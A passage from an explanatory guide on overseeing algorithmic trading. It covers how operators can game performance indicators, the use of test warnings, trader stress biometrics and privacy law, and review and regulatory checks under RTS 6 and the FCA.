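People who know that an indicator affects their pay or job may improve the indicator without making better decisions. An operator judged on response time can acknowledge every alert within seconds and investigate later. The log should therefore record when the operator made a decision and when it took effect, as well as when they acknowledged the alert.

An operator who is required to dismiss fewer warnings can raise the thresholds so that fewer appear, or split a $1,500 order into two $750 orders to stay below a $1,000 warning threshold. Someone who wants a low override rate can change the system's rules instead of reversing its trades. In the example, if the sale on day 3 had been banned, the owner might have tightened the stop-loss until the system sold the position.

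Indicators are harder to game when they are checked together. If the share of warnings dismissed falls from 60% to 20% while the number of warnings drops from 200 to 30, the improvement may come from looser thresholds. Counting how often each control is triggered, as ESMA recommends, would reveal the drop in warnings. A sudden rise in orders just below the threshold would be another clue.

A firm can also plant test warnings, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its study of permission prompts. It might add ten obviously wrong orders over a few months, with software set to block each one even if the operator approves it. An operator who catches nine of them is reading the warnings. The tests have to be rare because an operator who sees fake warnings every day may start to treat real ones as tests.

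The safest use of these indicators is to find problems with screens, limits and staffing. If operators lose a bonus for every reversed change, they have a reason to leave a bad change in place.

### Measuring traders' bodies

Some researchers have tried to measure operators' state of mind more directly. In a 2008 study, John Coates and Joe Herbert took saliva samples from 17 male traders in London over eight working days. The traders made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose with the variability of their results and with market volatility.

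The study is weak evidence for giving operators heart-rate monitors and restricting what they can do when they are stressed, because it was small and covered people making their own trades rather than supervising a system. If stress rises with market volatility, as the cortisol finding suggests, a monitor would also raise the alarm mostly in turbulent markets. The firm already knows that decisions are harder then, and that may be when it most needs someone to act.

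False alarms would be common as well. Suppose an operator makes a bad decision in 2% of working hours, and the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those hours and in 20% of the others. Only about one alarm in 13 would then come in an hour with a bad decision. Locking the operator out after every alarm would do more harm than good if it kept them from using the kill switch, so an alarm could at most require a second person to approve increases in risk.

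Recording heart rates seriously intrudes on privacy, because the data can reveal illness, pregnancy or poor sleep, none of which an employer needs to know to supervise trading. European data protection law gives health data special protection, and an employee's consent may not count as freely given if refusing could harm their career. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover detecting tiredness, because the law doesn't treat it as an emotion.

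The intervention log can provide warning signs that are less intrusive to collect than heart-rate data, such as how long someone has been on duty, how many alerts they have handled in the last hour, and whether their responses are getting slower. A firm that sees response times double after ten hours can shorten its shifts.

The log also records people's behaviour at work, or a private owner's finances. A saved copy of the approval screen is enough to judge a decision, so continuous screen recording and keystroke logs are rarely justified. The firm should decide beforehand who may read the log, for what purpose and for how long. A platform that pools customers' logs can usually remove names and exact balances first.

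### Who reviews the reviewer?

RTS 6 requires a firm's risk management function to write a report each year on the firm's algorithms and controls. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, must check the report, and senior managers must approve it. These reviews are only useful if the people involved can disagree with each other, so RTS 6 also requires risk and compliance staff to have enough authority to challenge the traders. However, the FCA found that some compliance staff didn't understand the controls well enough to do so.

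Some of the ten firms also had someone recheck a random sample of closed alerts about possible market abuse. The same method would work for interventions, but the sample has to be large enough. Suppose a reviewer closes 500 cases and gets ten of them wrong. Rechecking 25 cases (5%) gives only about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten mistakes. A 90% chance requires rechecking about 100. It is more efficient to recheck every case that involved a large sum or a higher risk limit, plus a small random sample of the rest.

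The second reviewer should judge each decision before seeing its shadow result. Otherwise they may approve of a reckless increase because it made money, or criticise a sensible sale because the price recovered. In the example log, the pause on day 10 was right given the information available, and would still have been right if it had cost $50.

A private owner usually has nobody else to check their decisions. Owners can review their own decisions a month later with the results hidden, although they will remember some of them. They could also show the log to a friend who has no access to the account. The platform can more easily run mechanical checks, such as comparing current settings with approved ones. But if it earns fees from frequent trading, it may have little reason to tell customers that they intervene too much or take too much risk.

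For firms, the last reviewer is the regulator, which sees only a small part of what happens. After its 2025 review, the FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal statements from a firm about its compliance. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA told a member of the public that it had made no further data requests since completing the review. An attestation makes it easier to hold someone responsible if it proves false, but the regulator still has to check the underlying records to find out whether it is true.
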